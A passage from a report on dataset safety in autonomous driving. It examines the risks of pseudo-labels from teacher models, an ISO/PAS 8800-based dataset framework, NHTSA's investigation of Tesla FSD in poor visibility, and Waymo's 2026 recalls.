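*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, comes closer to addressing the problem of machine-made labels. It turns the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 into a framework for checking datasets and lists nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

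The framework includes a hazard study, in which a team applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data and considers the consequences. For pseudo-labels, "no" could mean a cyclist without a label, "less" could mean too few labels at night, and "wrong" could mean a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian. The team can then write down what the student model would learn from each error and how to prevent that error. The method is slow and depends on experts thinking of the right problems.

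Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labelling makes errors, and that human review is slow because the errors are hard to predict. They use other large vision models to search for mistakes. These models could miss the same objects that the teacher model missed.

One example test causes a problem for hybrid training. It requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, and a set of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have annotations. If pseudo-labels don't count as annotations, any dataset with unlabelled footage fails. If they do count, a dataset can pass even if the teacher model missed half the pedestrians, because the test counts annotated images instead of labelled objects.

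Using pseudo-labels also requires an extra check that the training and test data are independent. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against putting neighbouring video frames in both sets, but information can also leak through the teacher. If the teacher trained on human labels from a test drive, it may label nearby training footage unusually well, and the student may then do better on that test than it would on a new street. The teacher's training data, like the student's, should therefore exclude the test drives.

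### The evidence a developer would need

The table lists what a developer could present for a model trained partly on pseudo-labels. The middle column gives the closest published basis. The entries in the last column are inferences from that basis and from the failures described in earlier sections, not clauses of ISO/PAS 8800.

| Evidence | Closest published basis | What pseudo-labels seem to require |
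|---|---|---|
| Origin of each label | Traceability, one of the nine dataset properties | A record of whether a person or a teacher made the label, who checked it, and which recording it came from |
| Teacher version | The development log in Hawkins's example | The teacher's weights and training data, and a list of the frames it labelled |
| Filter rules | The requirement to specify countermeasures for gaps in the data | The confidence threshold for each class, and whether rejected regions count as background |
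| Audited error rates | Random checks of human labels in Hawkins's example | Separate rates for false, misplaced and missing labels, in each important slice |
| Coverage of the operational design domain | Completeness, and the grid of conditions in Hawkins's example | Separate counts of human labels and pseudo-labels for each condition |
| Retesting when the teacher changes | Re-approval of a modified AI system before release, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe it | New audits of the labels and new slice tests of the retrained student |

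Engineers can easily record the teacher's version when a fixed teacher labels the footage once. In methods such as Unbiased Teacher, the teacher changes after every training step and its labels may never be saved. Engineers would then need to store the code, the starting weights, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the teacher. They also need to know which earlier teachers each later one was derived from, because an error can pass from one to the next.

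An audit has to look for missing labels as well as wrong ones. In an invented example, reviewers search 1,000 frames from different drives and find 400 cyclists. The teacher drew 290 cyclist boxes, of which 280 were correct. Checking only those boxes would give an accuracy of 97%, but searching the complete frames shows that the teacher missed 120 of the 400 cyclists, or 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

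If only 40 of those cyclists appeared at night and the teacher missed 20 of them, the estimated miss rate at night would be 50%, give or take about 15 points. The audit would need more night frames before anyone could rely on that figure.

The same example shows why new tests are needed even when the teacher improves overall. Suppose an updated teacher labels 320 of the 400 cyclists, up from 280. It could label 50 more by day but 10 fewer at night, which would raise the share it misses at night from 50% to 75%. Engineers can look for this by comparing the two teachers' labels on the same frames and inspecting any that the updated teacher dropped.

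### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that detects the road ahead using only cameras and requires driver supervision. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal.

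The alleged defect is in the software that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

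In those further crashes, therefore, FSD didn't keep track of the vehicle, and the monitor that should have warned the driver failed or reacted too late.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

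NHTSA also reports that Tesla described internal "data and labeling limitations". The phrase refers to Tesla's difficulty in consistently identifying and analysing crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes as a result. The passage does not cover the labels Tesla uses to train its models.

On the same day in March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that usually comes before any recall. The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* both put the new total at 3,203,754. EcoloAuto also reports that the total includes cars from model years up to 2026 and that NHTSA plans to examine six more incidents that may be related.

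### The questions NHTSA sent in July

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for much of the evidence that would help to explain the failures. For two versions of the visibility monitor, Tesla must report the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. It must also report the decision threshold and the counts of correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. NHTSA also asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor.

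NHTSA also asks about Tesla's updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false alarms and the unnecessary braking they cause. It asks whether Tesla did this by changing thresholds, expanding datasets or improving labels, and whether the changes led to more misses.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a monitor that detects glare correctly may not help if the driver overlooks the warning.

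NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility leaves out some conditions in which detectors do badly. It covers only conditions the car can't clear, and a footnote gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may clear. The investigation is therefore unlikely to show how well FSD detects pedestrians on an ordinary dark street.

Tesla's answer to NHTSA's information request was due on 12 August 2026. Neither of the two NHTSA documents records an outcome, and the request itself is not a finding that a defect exists. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reportedly in use. The system's reported use doesn't by itself establish that it caused the crashes or that poor visibility played a part.

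### Failing to see a hazard, or choosing badly

Waymo's 2026 recalls concern flooded roads, construction zones and closed freeway lanes. In each, a car could fail to recognise the hazard, or recognise it and still choose a dangerous path. The examples below are illustrations, not findings from the recalls.

| Situation | Failure to recognise the hazard | Wrong decision after recognising it |
|---|---|---|
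| Flooded road | The software takes deep water for a wet road surface | It identifies the water but slows down instead of stopping |
| Construction zone | It misses the cones or a worker | It finds the cones but drives through a gap between them |
| Closed freeway lane | It misses the barrier or the sign | It recognises the closure but plans its lane change too late |

The subject of a recall doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, and the remedy may not either. For example, keeping cars away from areas with flood warnings would reduce the risk whether the software had failed to detect the water or had misjudged it.

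Recordings from the car can often show whether recognition or the later decision failed. Recognition failed if a barrier never appeared in the perception software's output, but the decision was at fault if the software reported the barrier early enough for the car to stop. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for this kind of evidence: video of each crash, a reconstruction of what the car's display would have shown, and the path the software planned. The two failures are harder to tell apart in a model that turns images directly into a path, because it may not list the objects it has found.

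The difference matters for hybrid training because a missing pseudo-label most directly affects recognition. But a planner can also learn from unlabelled driving, as Waymo's teacher-student training suggests, so a wrong decision could still come from a problem with the training data.

### What the records can't show

Neither of NHTSA's Tesla documents mentions unlabelled footage, pseudo-labels or self-supervised pre-training. NHTSA asks about the size and contents of Tesla's datasets, but not whether people or models produced the labels. Even complete answers might therefore leave the role of pseudo-labels unclear. Tesla can also ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, and the public would then see only a redacted version.

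A crash in glare has several possible explanations that don't involve pseudo-labels. The camera image may have contained too little information for any model to find the vehicle ahead. People may have labelled too few scenes with glare, or the monitor's threshold may have been too high. The driver may have had a warning but too little time to react.

The nine crashes also aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, which would require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility and a reliable count of crashes. NHTSA suspects that crashes are under-reported. In its letter, it asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not for mileage in fog, glare or dust.

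To connect a crash to training on unlabelled footage, investigators would need to know which labels the model trained on and where they came from. They could then train a second model without the unlabelled footage, keep everything else the same, and run both models on the recording of the crash. If only the model trained with the unlabelled footage missed the vehicle, and the result held over several training runs, that would be evidence that the footage contributed.
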